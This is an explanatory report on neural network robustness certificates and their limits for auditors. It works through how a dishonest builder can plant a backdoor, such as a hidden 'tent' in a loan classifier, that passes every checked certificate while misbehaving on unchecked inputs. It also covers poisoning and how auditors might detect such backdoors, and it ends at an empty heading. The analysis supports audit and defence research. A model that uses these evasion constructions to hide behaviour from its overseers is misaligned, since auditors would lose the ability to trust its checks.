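# Neural networks that pass local robustness checks but misbehave on other inputs

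## What does a local robustness certificate promise?

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in a small region around one given input. A network can do very well on ordinary inputs and still change its answer completely after an alteration that a person would not notice, such as a faint distortion of a photograph. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but failing to find any does not rule them out, so a certificate is needed to prove that a region contains none.

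Much of the early work concerned networks whose makers wanted them to be safe, such as those in aircraft and self-driving cars. A certificate's value is harder to judge when whoever trained the network may be hiding something from the people who have to rely on it. Judging it requires knowing fairly exactly what the proof covers.

### Classifiers and perturbation sets

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The network is arranged in layers, and each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights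 and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets their values.

A classifier is a network that outputs a class score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The score margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

Ideally, a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) would prove that a classifier is right about everything, but nobody can write that property down. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people train networks to recognise cats because they have no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Robustness needs no such definition. It compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the truth, so it is easy to state for any classifier.

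A local robustness certificate needs a definition of a small change, and changes are usually measured with a norm. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation set around an input x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x, in the chosen norm, is at most some radius ε.

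The L∞ and L2 norms allow different changes to an image. Image researchers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an L∞ radius of 2/255 lets every colour value move up or down by up to two steps. Moving all 3,072 values of a small image by two steps gives a change with an L2 norm of just under 0.435, so an L2 radius of 0.435 covers it. That L2 radius also covers a change of about 110 steps to one colour value alone, which the L∞ radius excludes.

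With a norm and a radius in hand, a network N is locally robust at x if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x') = N(x).$$

Local robustness means that the network gives every input in the perturbation set the same label as x. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of scores, requiring that x's label score higher than every other label throughout the set. A certificate is a verifier's proof that the condition holds for one x and one ε. A checked input is an input around which someone runs this check.

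### How a verifier proves it

A perturbation set holds far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them together. One way is to search exactly over the states of the network's ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Fixing every ReLU's state reduces the network to a set of linear equations, for which standard solvers can quickly decide whether any input in the perturbation set gets a different label. If no combination of states yields such an input, the network is robust at x.

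Checking every combination of ReLU states is hard because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ of them. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their algorithm, Reluplex, skips most of these. When the perturbation set is small, many ReLUs stay in one state throughout it, and Reluplex identifies them so that it doesn't have to check the other state. The general problem is still NP-complete, so the computation can take impractically long for some networks.

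Bound propagation takes much less computation. The verifier starts from the range that each input number can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each node's value. This gives a lower limit on the lead of x's label, and if that limit is above zero, the proof is done. Because the calculated ranges always contain the true values, the method never proves a false claim. It can fail to prove a true one if the ranges are too wide.

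A toy case, modelled on one of the constructions that Troxell and colleagues use to strain verifiers, shows how the failure comes about. Suppose some quantity s inside the network can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the lead of x's label is

$$0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s).$$

Since s + 1 is always larger than s, the lead never drops below 0.5 and the network is robust. Simple bound propagation bounds the two ReLU terms separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same s. It puts ReLU(s+1) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(s) between 0 and 1, then combines the worst value of each to get a lead of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, even though no single s produces both values.

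We can now split the problem at s = 0. For negative s, ReLU(s) is zero and the lower limit on the lead is 0.5. For positive s, ReLU(s+1) is at least 1 and ReLU(s) is at most 1, so the limit is again 0.5 and both halves pass. This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier splits the problem, bounds each piece, and repeats until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes bound propagation combined with branch-and-bound as the state of the art.

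*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Exact search and branch-and-bound can be both sound and complete given unlimited time, but in practice they have a time limit and return "unknown" when they reach it. Soundness matters more when checking a stranger's network, because an incomplete verifier rejects some good networks while an unsound one accepts bad ones. From here on, this report assumes that the verifier is sound for the network as deployed. Rounding errors can break this assumption, and Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in deployment from the exact-arithmetic version that a verifier analyses.

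### How large a network can be

In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports that complete methods and the tighter incomplete ones could by then handle networks of the size people use for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and that only looser methods could handle larger networks.

The best current evidence comes from the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on tasks for networks ranging from ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 of the VGG16 tasks.

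That figure makes the field look a little more capable than it is, because some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same competition included two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and let every colour value change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases within the limit of 100 seconds per case, after the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy ones. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

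The competition's text tasks are further behind. Their sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and take a 30-number summary of each sentence as input.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers one input, so an audit usually summarizes results over a test set of inputs with known labels. The auditor runs the verifier on each input at a fixed radius and reports the certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly and the verifier certifies. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet, in the last row, is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

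| Data and L∞ radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |

In the top row, the network labelled 8,354 images correctly, and the verifier certified 6,604 of those. For the other 1,750, it either found a counterexample or ran out of time. The true share of images that are both correctly labelled and robust could be as high as 72.62%, if all 658 timeouts were on such images. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on that share, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one.

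These numbers don't show which of the first two networks is more robust. The wider one, in the second row, scores nearly six points lower, but the verifier gave up on it more than twice as often, so its true share could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. A fourfold increase in the radius goes with a drop in certified accuracy from about two thirds to about one third, and the network trained for the larger radius is also much less accurate on unaltered images.

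### Stability, correctness and coverage

Certified accuracy packs together stability, correctness and coverage, and it is easy to credit the certificate with all of them.

The verifier proves only stability, meaning that the label does not change within the perturbation set. Evidence that the label is correct comes from whoever labelled the test set. Without those labels, a certificate does not limit how often the network is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. Other networks can be confidently wrong about a single photograph, and then, as Brau and colleagues note, the certificate only guarantees that the network stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

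Cullen and colleagues trace part of the confusion to wording. Researchers often describe a certified radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it is actually a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. The two descriptions agree only if the network labeled the original input correctly. Researchers can assume this in academic experiments because they know the correct labels, but those labels aren't available when a network is in use.

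Coverage is the question of where anybody checked. Ten thousand certificates establish stability in ten thousand small regions. Logic alone gives nothing about an input outside them, and this is no secret among the people who build verifiers. Katz and colleagues listed it in 2017 as the first of two drawbacks of local robustness: the verifier checks individual points in an infinite input space, and the result does not necessarily carry over to the points that nobody checked. (Their other complaint was that somebody has to choose a radius for each point. An input deep inside the territory of one label ought to be very robust, while an input close to a genuine border between two labels ought not to be.)

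They thought that drawing the checked points at random, from a distribution meant to represent the input space, might partly help, but they left how to pick the points as an open problem. They tested five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network, under a stricter condition that limits how far any score may move. Three passed with the tightest tolerance and all five with the loosest, but the slowest of those proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine. They also defined a global version of robustness, covering a whole region of inputs at once, and found it much harder to prove.

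Random sampling is a sensible answer if a network has a few accidental weak spots, which is the case Katz and colleagues were writing about. It is less reassuring if somebody placed the weak spots deliberately.

### Builder, auditor and backdoor

Here, the builder is the party that trains and supplies the network, and the auditor is the party that checks it before or during use. The worry that a builder might be malicious is about as old as Katz's paper. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) noted that many users have a cloud service train their networks or start from a network that somebody else trained. They showed, first with a classifier for handwritten digits, that a malicious builder can supply a network that performs excellently on the user's own samples but badly on inputs the builder chooses.

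*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The firm makes the classifier approve any application whose requested amount ends in a certain pattern of digits. An applicant who is refused a loan of 20,000 would then be approved if they asked for, say, 20,013. The firm can sell the pattern to people who want loans.

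The pattern of digits is the trigger, and the automatic approval it switches on is the backdoor. More generally, a backdoor is behaviour the builder planted that appears only when a trigger is present, and a trigger is a change to an input, or a kind of input, that switches on that behaviour. A trigger need not be a small change. For example, it could be any application from a particular street, with no digits altered.

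The builder controls the training data, the training procedure, including its random choices, and the final parameters, and knows the trigger. The builder can probably also guess much about the audit, since the standard test sets are public and a few radii, such as 2/255 and 8/255, are common. The auditor chooses the inputs to check, the norm, the radius, the verifier and the time limit. Verifiers of the kind described above use the network's parameters in their calculations, so an auditor who runs one has full access to the network, which Goldwasser and colleagues call white-box access. With black-box access, the auditor could only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even with white-box access, the auditor does not know how the parameters were produced or which inputs the builder has in mind.

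The bank can test the classifier on past applications that it withheld from the firm. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that such spot checks miss bad behaviour on inputs that are rare in the bank's data, and the firm can make the final digits that trigger the bad behaviour as rare as it likes. Certificates are a stronger test. If the bank verifies a refused application with a perturbation set that includes changes to the last digits of the amount, a certificate proves that no pattern of digits in that set will turn the refusal into an approval. It proves nothing about the next applicant, whose application the bank did not check, so a builder can supply a network that has valid certificates for the checked applications but misbehaves on other inputs.

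## How can a network pass every check and still misbehave?

A network that takes a single number as input shows how a builder can hide bad behaviour between the perturbation sets, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose each loan application to the bank contains a single number x, a credit rating between 0 and 10. The honest network gives the score x − 5, and a positive score means "approve". The auditor checks the ratings 1, 3, 7 and 9 with a radius of 0.5.

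| Checked input | Perturbation set | Honest scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −4.5 to −3.5 | refuse |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | −2.5 to −1.5 | refuse |
| 7 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | approve |
| 9 | 8.5 to 9.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | approve |

The score keeps its sign throughout each perturbation set, so the honest network earns all four certificates.

Now suppose that the builder wants the network to refuse applicants rated close to 8. The builder subtracts this function from the honest score:

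$$T(x) = 20\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-7.7) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-8) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-8.3)].$$

T is zero except for a tent-shaped bump between 7.7 and 8.3. Below 7.7, all three ReLUs are inactive, so T is zero. Between 7.7 and 8, only the first is active, so T equals 20(x − 7.7) and rises to 6. Between 8 and 8.3, the second is also active, so T equals 20(8.3 − x) and falls back to zero. Above 8.3, all three are active and the x terms cancel, leaving 20(−7.7 + 16 − 8.3) = 0.

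The altered score, x − 5 − T(x), therefore differs from the original score only between 7.7 and 8.3. Of the two nearest perturbation sets, one ends at 7.5 and the other begins at 8.5, so the change affects neither. Every row of the table is still true of the altered network, and all four certificates are valid.

At a rating of 8, the unaltered score is 3 and the altered score is 3 − 6 = −3. The label flips where the altered score crosses zero. This happens where x − 5 = 20(x − 7.7) on the left side of the tent and where x − 5 = 20(8.3 − x) on the right, which gives x = 149/19 (about 7.84) and x = 171/21 (about 8.14). The network wrongly refuses everyone between those two ratings, which is about 3% of the input range.

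A fifth check at 8 exposes the tent. Its perturbation set runs from 7.5, where the score is 2.5, to 8.5, and includes 8, where the score is −3. The label changes inside the set, so no sound verifier can certify it. Any check centred between about 7.34 and 8.64 would also fail, because its perturbation set would overlap the harmful region. The tent went undetected only because the auditor didn't check near it, and a builder who knew about the fifth check in advance could put the tent somewhere else, such as the wide gap between 3.5 and 6.5.

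Ten checks of radius 0.5 would cover the whole range from 0 to 10, but the auditor couldn't require every check to pass, because even the network without the tent fails near 5, where its label should change. A small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and covering that whole space would take far too many checks. A limit on how steeply the score may change would exclude the tent, whose sides give the score slopes of −19 and 21 instead of 1, but a local certificate sets no such limit.

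### Easy verification does not remove the freedom

If planted behaviour makes a network harder to verify, an auditor could screen out networks that contain it by accepting only those that pass a simple verifier.

At first the example seems to bear this out. Simple bound propagation fails on the check at 9. Over the ratings from 8.5 to 9.5, it puts the three ReLU terms between 0.8 and 1.8, between 0.5 and 1.5, and between 0.2 and 1.2. Combining the worst value of each gives a lower limit of 3.5 − 36 + 20 − 24 = −36.5 for a score that never actually drops below 3.5. (A verifier that tracks ReLU states has no trouble here, since all three ReLUs stay active throughout the set and the network reduces to x − 5.)

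The builder can get round this by writing the same tent differently:

$$T(x) = 20\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-8) - \mathrm{ReLU}(8-x)\big).$$

The two inner ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 8, so the function is unchanged. Over the ratings from 8.5 to 9.5, the first inner term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second is zero. The input to the outer ReLU is then between −1.2 and −0.2, so its output is exactly zero. Bound propagation now gives the true range of scores, 3.5 to 4.5, and this check passes. The other three pass in the same way.

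Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that such a rewriting always exists, at least approximately. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance δ above zero. Then there is a ReLU network n that stays within δ of f and for which simple bound propagation is nearly exact. For every box B of inputs, if l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and n♯(B) is the range that bound propagation calculates, then

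$$[l+\delta,\; u-\delta] \subseteq n^{\sharp}(B) \subseteq [l-\delta,\; u+\delta].$$

An L∞ perturbation set is a box, so the theorem applies to it directly. Boxes can also cover the perturbation sets of other norms.

The proof cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice out of flat-topped bumps. Each network outputs exactly 1 on any box where f is clearly above its slice and exactly 0 on any box where f is clearly below it, and bound propagation computes those values without error. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on a box can make the calculated range too wide.

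Networks trained for certification were much less accurate than ordinary ones, and Baader and colleagues wanted to know whether a fundamental limit was the cause. They proved that there is no such limit. But their theorem holds for every continuous function, including ones a dishonest builder would choose.

If the auditor checks a finite number of inputs, and perturbation sets with different labels do not touch, the builder can choose a continuous score that is correct on all of those sets and does whatever the builder likes elsewhere, apart from the ramps needed to keep it continuous. As long as δ is smaller than the score's smallest distance from zero on the checked sets, the theorem guarantees a network that passes every check with the simplest verifier. In the loan example, the score is at least 1.5 from zero on every checked set, so δ = 1 works. Bound propagation then puts the score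 between −3.5 and −0.5 around the rating 3 and between 0.5 and 3.5 around the rating 7. The score at 8 is between −4 and −2, so the network still refuses the loan.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, which gives the builder slightly more freedom. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for networks that use ordinary floating-point numbers, and it covers most common activation functions. For any function, continuous or not, there is a network for which bound propagation gives exactly the minimum and maximum of the function's rounded values on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. An exact-arithmetic ReLU network is continuous, so the tent needs sloping sides and some width. Floating point allows only finitely many inputs, so the harmful region can be a single input.

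These are existence results, and they don't make certified networks easy to train. Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks for CIFAR-10 have less than 63% accuracy, compared with more than 99% for ordinary networks. Training is hard for honest and dishonest builders alike because the network must be both accurate and certifiable at the checked inputs. Adding a tent far from those inputs is a separate and much easier task.

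### How large the network has to be

Baader and colleagues leave the size of their network to later work, and their construction would be impractical for images because it places bumps on a grid. A grid with only ten steps along each of 3,072 input numbers has more than 10³⁰⁷² points. If a network had to be that large to pass every check and still misbehave, the theorem would be of no practical interest.

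Research on robust memorization gives much smaller figures. A network robustly memorizes N labelled points if it gives each point's assigned label to every input in a ball of fixed radius around that point. The labels can be arbitrary. A builder who has seen an audit in advance faces nearly the same task, with the checked inputs as the points and the perturbation sets as the balls.

What matters is how large the balls are compared with the distance between the classes. Let s be half the smallest distance between two points with different labels, and let ρ = ε/s, with distances measured in the L2 norm. If ρ is above 1, two balls with different labels overlap and no network can satisfy both. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how many parameters are enough for each value of ρ between 0 and 1, where d is the number of input numbers:

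| Ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), with a small error |
| from there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

(Each row leaves out an extra d parameters for connecting the inputs.)

The first row is the number of parameters needed to memorize the points with no balls around them, so very small balls require no extra parameters. In the second row, the network may mislabel part of a ball. That part can be arbitrarily small, but a sound verifier won't certify a ball that contains any error. For a complete certificate in this range, the figure to use is the older one of about N parameters. Kim and colleagues derive it from a construction in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025), whose widest layer grows only with the logarithm of N.

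Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any network design that can robustly memorize every set of N points needs a number of parameters P of at least the order of

$$P = \Omega\!\left((\rho^2 \min\{N,d\}+1)\,d + \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt{d}\right\}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

The first term comes from a geometric argument about d + 1 points. One point is at the origin and has one label. The other d points are at distance 1 from it, one along each axis, and have the other label. Here s is 1/2, so each ball has radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m nodes, it calculates m weighted sums of the input, and any two inputs with the same sums get the same output. The directions in which an input can move without changing these sums form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. Whatever the weights are, at least one of the axis points lies within √(m/d) of that subspace. If ρ is larger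 than √(m/d), some input in that point's ball has the same sums as some input in the origin's ball, and the network must misclassify one of them. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d nodes, each with d weights.

For 10,000 points with 3,072 input numbers each, any ρ above about 1/277 falls in the last row of the table. At ρ = 0.1, the formulas give roughly 9 million parameters as sufficient and 100,000 as necessary. At ρ = 0.5, they give about 6 billion as sufficient and 2.4 million as necessary. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they indicate only rough size, and the gap between the bounds is still wide. But 9 million parameters is far fewer than the 138 million in VGG16, a network that verifiers already handle on some tasks.

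The builder can also add planted points to the set, with any labels. In the last row, the sufficient number of parameters is proportional to N, so adding 100 planted points to 10,000 checked ones raises it by 1% if the planted points are far from everything else. A planted point close to a checked input with a different label raises it more because it reduces s. Halving s doubles ρ and multiplies the sufficient number by 16.

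The lower bound gives little reason to think an auditor could prevent such misbehavior by insisting on a small network. It applies to designs that must be able to fit any labels on any points, and a dishonest builder doesn't need that ability. In the loan example, the network follows the honest rule almost everywhere, and the tent in its first form adds three ReLUs. A size limit that allows a useful classifier would probably also allow a similar addition.

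### Memorization capacity

A better way to limit the builder might be to restrict the kind of function the network can compute. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorization capacity, which measures how much freedom a class of models has left once it gives the right answer on real data.

Take a class H of classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, a distribution D that real inputs come from, and a true labelling h\*. The class can memorize k irrelevant sets if there are k non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ, with no overlap, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ some classifier ĥ in H satisfies

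$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest possible k. Real inputs must fall in those sets with probability zero, because ĥ has to agree with the truth on real data whichever labels the sets receive. The capacity is at most the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs a class can label in every possible way.

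Manoj and Blum used this quantity to study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to an honest trainer's training set. The attacker takes inputs from one class, applies a patch that doesn't change their true label, and labels them as the other class. The trainer then picks a classifier from H with the fewest training errors. The attack succeeds if that classifier is accurate on clean inputs but gives the attacker's label to nearly all patched inputs.

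They proved that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the available patches can produce, and that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. When an attack exists, the number of poisoned examples it needs does not grow with the number of clean ones, so the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of a large training set.

A class with zero capacity must be very rigid. Suppose the inputs are points on a disc, real inputs can fall anywhere on it, and the classifiers are straight lines through the centre. To mislabel any point off the true line, the builder has to turn the line, which mislabels a whole wedge of the disc. Some real inputs fall in that wedge, so the error shows up in ordinary data.

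The same kind of classifier has plenty of capacity when the data leave some directions unused. For example, a loan application form might have a field that is zero on every genuine application. A linear classifier's weight on that field has no effect on genuine applicants, so it can take any value. If the weight is large and positive, someone who knows about it can fill in the field and be approved. Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers with d inputs have a capacity of at least d − s when the data occupy only s dimensions.

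Another of their examples closely matches the tent. Inputs are spread evenly over an interval, the true label changes s times along it, and the class contains every function whose label changes at most k times. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) proves that the capacity is at least (k − s)/2, rounded down, because memorizing a wrong label at one point adds at most two changes. The honest loan rule changes label once, at 5, and the tent adds two more changes, at 7.84 and 8.14. A class that allows three changes therefore has a capacity of at least 1.

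The tent is not an exact match for Manoj and Blum's example, in which the hidden set is a single point with probability zero. The tent has some width, and if ratings were spread evenly, it would cover 3% of applicants. The builder can hide it, in the sense of the definition, only by placing it in a gap in the data. If there is one, a large enough ReLU network can fit any number of narrow tents into it.

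### Poisoned digits, with and without adversarial training

Manoj and Blum also tried a poisoning attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they labeled the poisoned images 0. They trained a small network twice, once normally and once with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm looks for the most damaging change to each image within the perturbation set, and the network trains on the altered image. The perturbation set had an L∞ radius of 0.3, so it included the trigger.

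| Poisoned share of training set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 6% | 41% |

With ordinary training, the backdoor worked on every image once 5% of the training set was poisoned, while the error on clean test images stayed at 1% or 2%, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Adversarial training almost eliminated the backdoor and also produced a warning sign. The share of training images that the attack algorithm could get the network to mislabel (last column) rose with the amount of poison, because the poisoned labels conflict with robustness. If a network gives one label to everything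 within 0.3 of a clean 7, it must label the patched 7 as a 7, which the poisoned training set counts as an error.

Manoj and Blum estimated the robust error in this experiment by attacking the networks and did not certify any of them, so the true figure could be higher.

The result also depends heavily on the perturbation set. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tests on CIFAR-10 with a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. After adversarial training with an L∞ radius of 12/255, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. At 16/255 it almost disappeared, but accuracy on clean images fell to about 70%. Training against small shifts in the positions of pixels removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy around 85%. Below 12/255, a larger radius made the backdoor more effective. This fits a pattern that *The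 Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes across several earlier studies, in which robustness to some adversarial attacks can leave a model more vulnerable to backdoors. Training for robustness therefore doesn't reliably prevent backdoors, even when the person doing the training is honest.

### When the builder is the adversary

In all of these experiments, the trainer is honest and only the data are poisoned. The attacker doesn't control the training procedure, so the number of poisoned examples matters and adversarial training can hinder the attack. A dishonest builder has neither problem. The builder wrote the tent directly into the parameters, so it needed no poisoned data. The builder can also skip adversarial training, or do it properly and add the backdoor afterwards. The robust training error no longer serves as a warning, because the builder is the one who sees it.

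Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a builder can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network by tampering only with the random choices in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the network's parameters.

The zero-capacity theorem holds up better because it depends on which classifiers exist in the class, not on how anyone trained them. If the auditor could restrict the builder to a class with zero capacity, the builder could not hide a backdoor in a region of probability zero. But the builder usually chooses the architecture, and the networks people want for images are much more flexible. The definition also requires perfect agreement with the truth on real data, whereas a dishonest builder can accept a few errors, as long as real inputs reach the harmful region too rarely for a test set of ordinary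 size to include one.

The auditor does have one advantage over the poisoned trainer, the freedom to wait until the builder has handed over the network before choosing which inputs to check. The builder of the loan classifier could safely place the tent between 7.5 and 8.5 only by knowing or guessing that nobody would check there.

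## How much do the checked inputs say about the unchecked ones?

An auditor who waits for the finished network before choosing inputs can still miss the harmful region, because the auditor can check only a limited number of inputs. The chance of missing it depends on how much the checks cover. Coverage can mean the share of all possible inputs, by volume, that lie inside some certified perturbation set, or the share of inputs in real use that would be certified if checked. For images, ten thousand certificates cover almost no volume but can still support a strong claim about real use.

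### Coverage by volume

At an L∞ radius of 8/255, the perturbation set spans at most 16/255 of each colour value's range, or about 6.3%. (It spans less if the value is close to 0 or 1.) For the 3,072 values of a small colour image, it therefore fills at most

$$\left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3694}$$

of the cube that contains all possible images. Ten thousand certificates raise the figure to about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ at most.

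A larger radius doesn't help much. A single box would have to span 99.98% of the range of every colour value to fill even half of the cube. Such a box would contain nearly every picture anyone could take, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label.

The number of boxes needed to tile the whole input space depends mainly on its dimension. Sixteen intervals of width 16/255 cover the range of one coordinate, so a d-dimensional space needs 16^d boxes.

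| Input numbers | Boxes of radius 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | about 1 million |
| 9 | about 69 billion |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | about 10⁹⁴⁴ |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

A million boxes is a realistic number, which is why aircraft networks are a popular test case for verifiers. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks. Each takes five inputs (the distance and angle to another aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice. Because the inputs are few and have physical meanings, an engineer can write a rule for a whole region, such as never advising a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and slow.

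A rule like this also avoids a problem with the loan classifier, where the auditor couldn't require every check to pass because the correct label changes at 5. A rule for a region lists the acceptable answers, so the network can switch between them. Katz and colleagues point out that a verifier can divide a region into parts and check each part on a separate machine. The parts can differ in size. Where the network is close to linear, a verifier can often prove that the rule holds throughout a large box in one step, so it needs small boxes only elsewhere.

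Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, verified a network that predicts how a person will move from nine numbers, the components of three recent velocities. They divided the input region into only 250 parts, compared with the 69 billion in the table. They estimated the coverage rate, the fraction of the region's volume that was verified, by drawing random points from the region and counting how many fell in a verified part. The rate was between 93% and 100%, depending on the method and on whether the inputs or the network changed over time. The verifier reached no verdict on the remaining few per cent. This may only be because the verifier is imprecise, but a dishonest builder would want the harmful region to be there.

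Wei and Liu could calculate a coverage rate because they had a formula for the region, which limits each velocity and allows only small changes from one velocity to the next. Nobody has a formula like that for photographs. For an object detector that processes a video stream, Wei and Liu say that verifying all potential images in advance is impossible, and they suggest verifying around each image as it arrives.

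### Working backwards from the answer

A verifier can also start from an answer and look for all the inputs that produce it. For a network f, an input region X and a set of outputs Y, the preimage is

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X \mid f(x) \in Y\}.$$

In the loan example, the preimage of "refuse" for the altered network consists of the ratings from 0 to 5 and the ratings between 7.84 and 8.14. An auditor who had this list would see the tent without having to guess where to look.

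Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that computing exact preimages is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. On small networks for another aircraft collision-avoidance system, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on average and needed 131 boxes to describe the preimage.

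Most researchers therefore settle for an approximation, a set of boxes that lie inside the preimage and fill at least a chosen fraction of its volume. PREMAP, which proves that each box it returns lies inside the preimage, covered 90.8% of the same preimages with 15 boxes in 12.8 seconds. On a harder flight-control task with a 90% target, it covered only 78.7%, using 1,002 boxes and 656 seconds. Marzari and colleagues' own method, RF-ProVe, reached 90.08% on that task with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. But RF-ProVe tests its boxes with random samples instead of proving them, and about 0.3% of the volume it returned lay outside the preimage.

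These compromises are reasonable for debugging a network built in good faith but risky if the builder is dishonest. The ratings from 0 to 5 make up 94% of the preimage of "refuse", so an approximation with 90% coverage can miss the tent completely. A box that is 99.7% pure can also contain a harmful region in the other 0.3%. Approximate preimages are safer as hints about where to look. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses them to guide training and then formally verifies the trained network.

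Marzari and colleagues left images out of their tests. They argue that a region of pixel values has little meaning for a safety analysis, and that existing methods already struggled with the flight-control task.

### Larger certified regions

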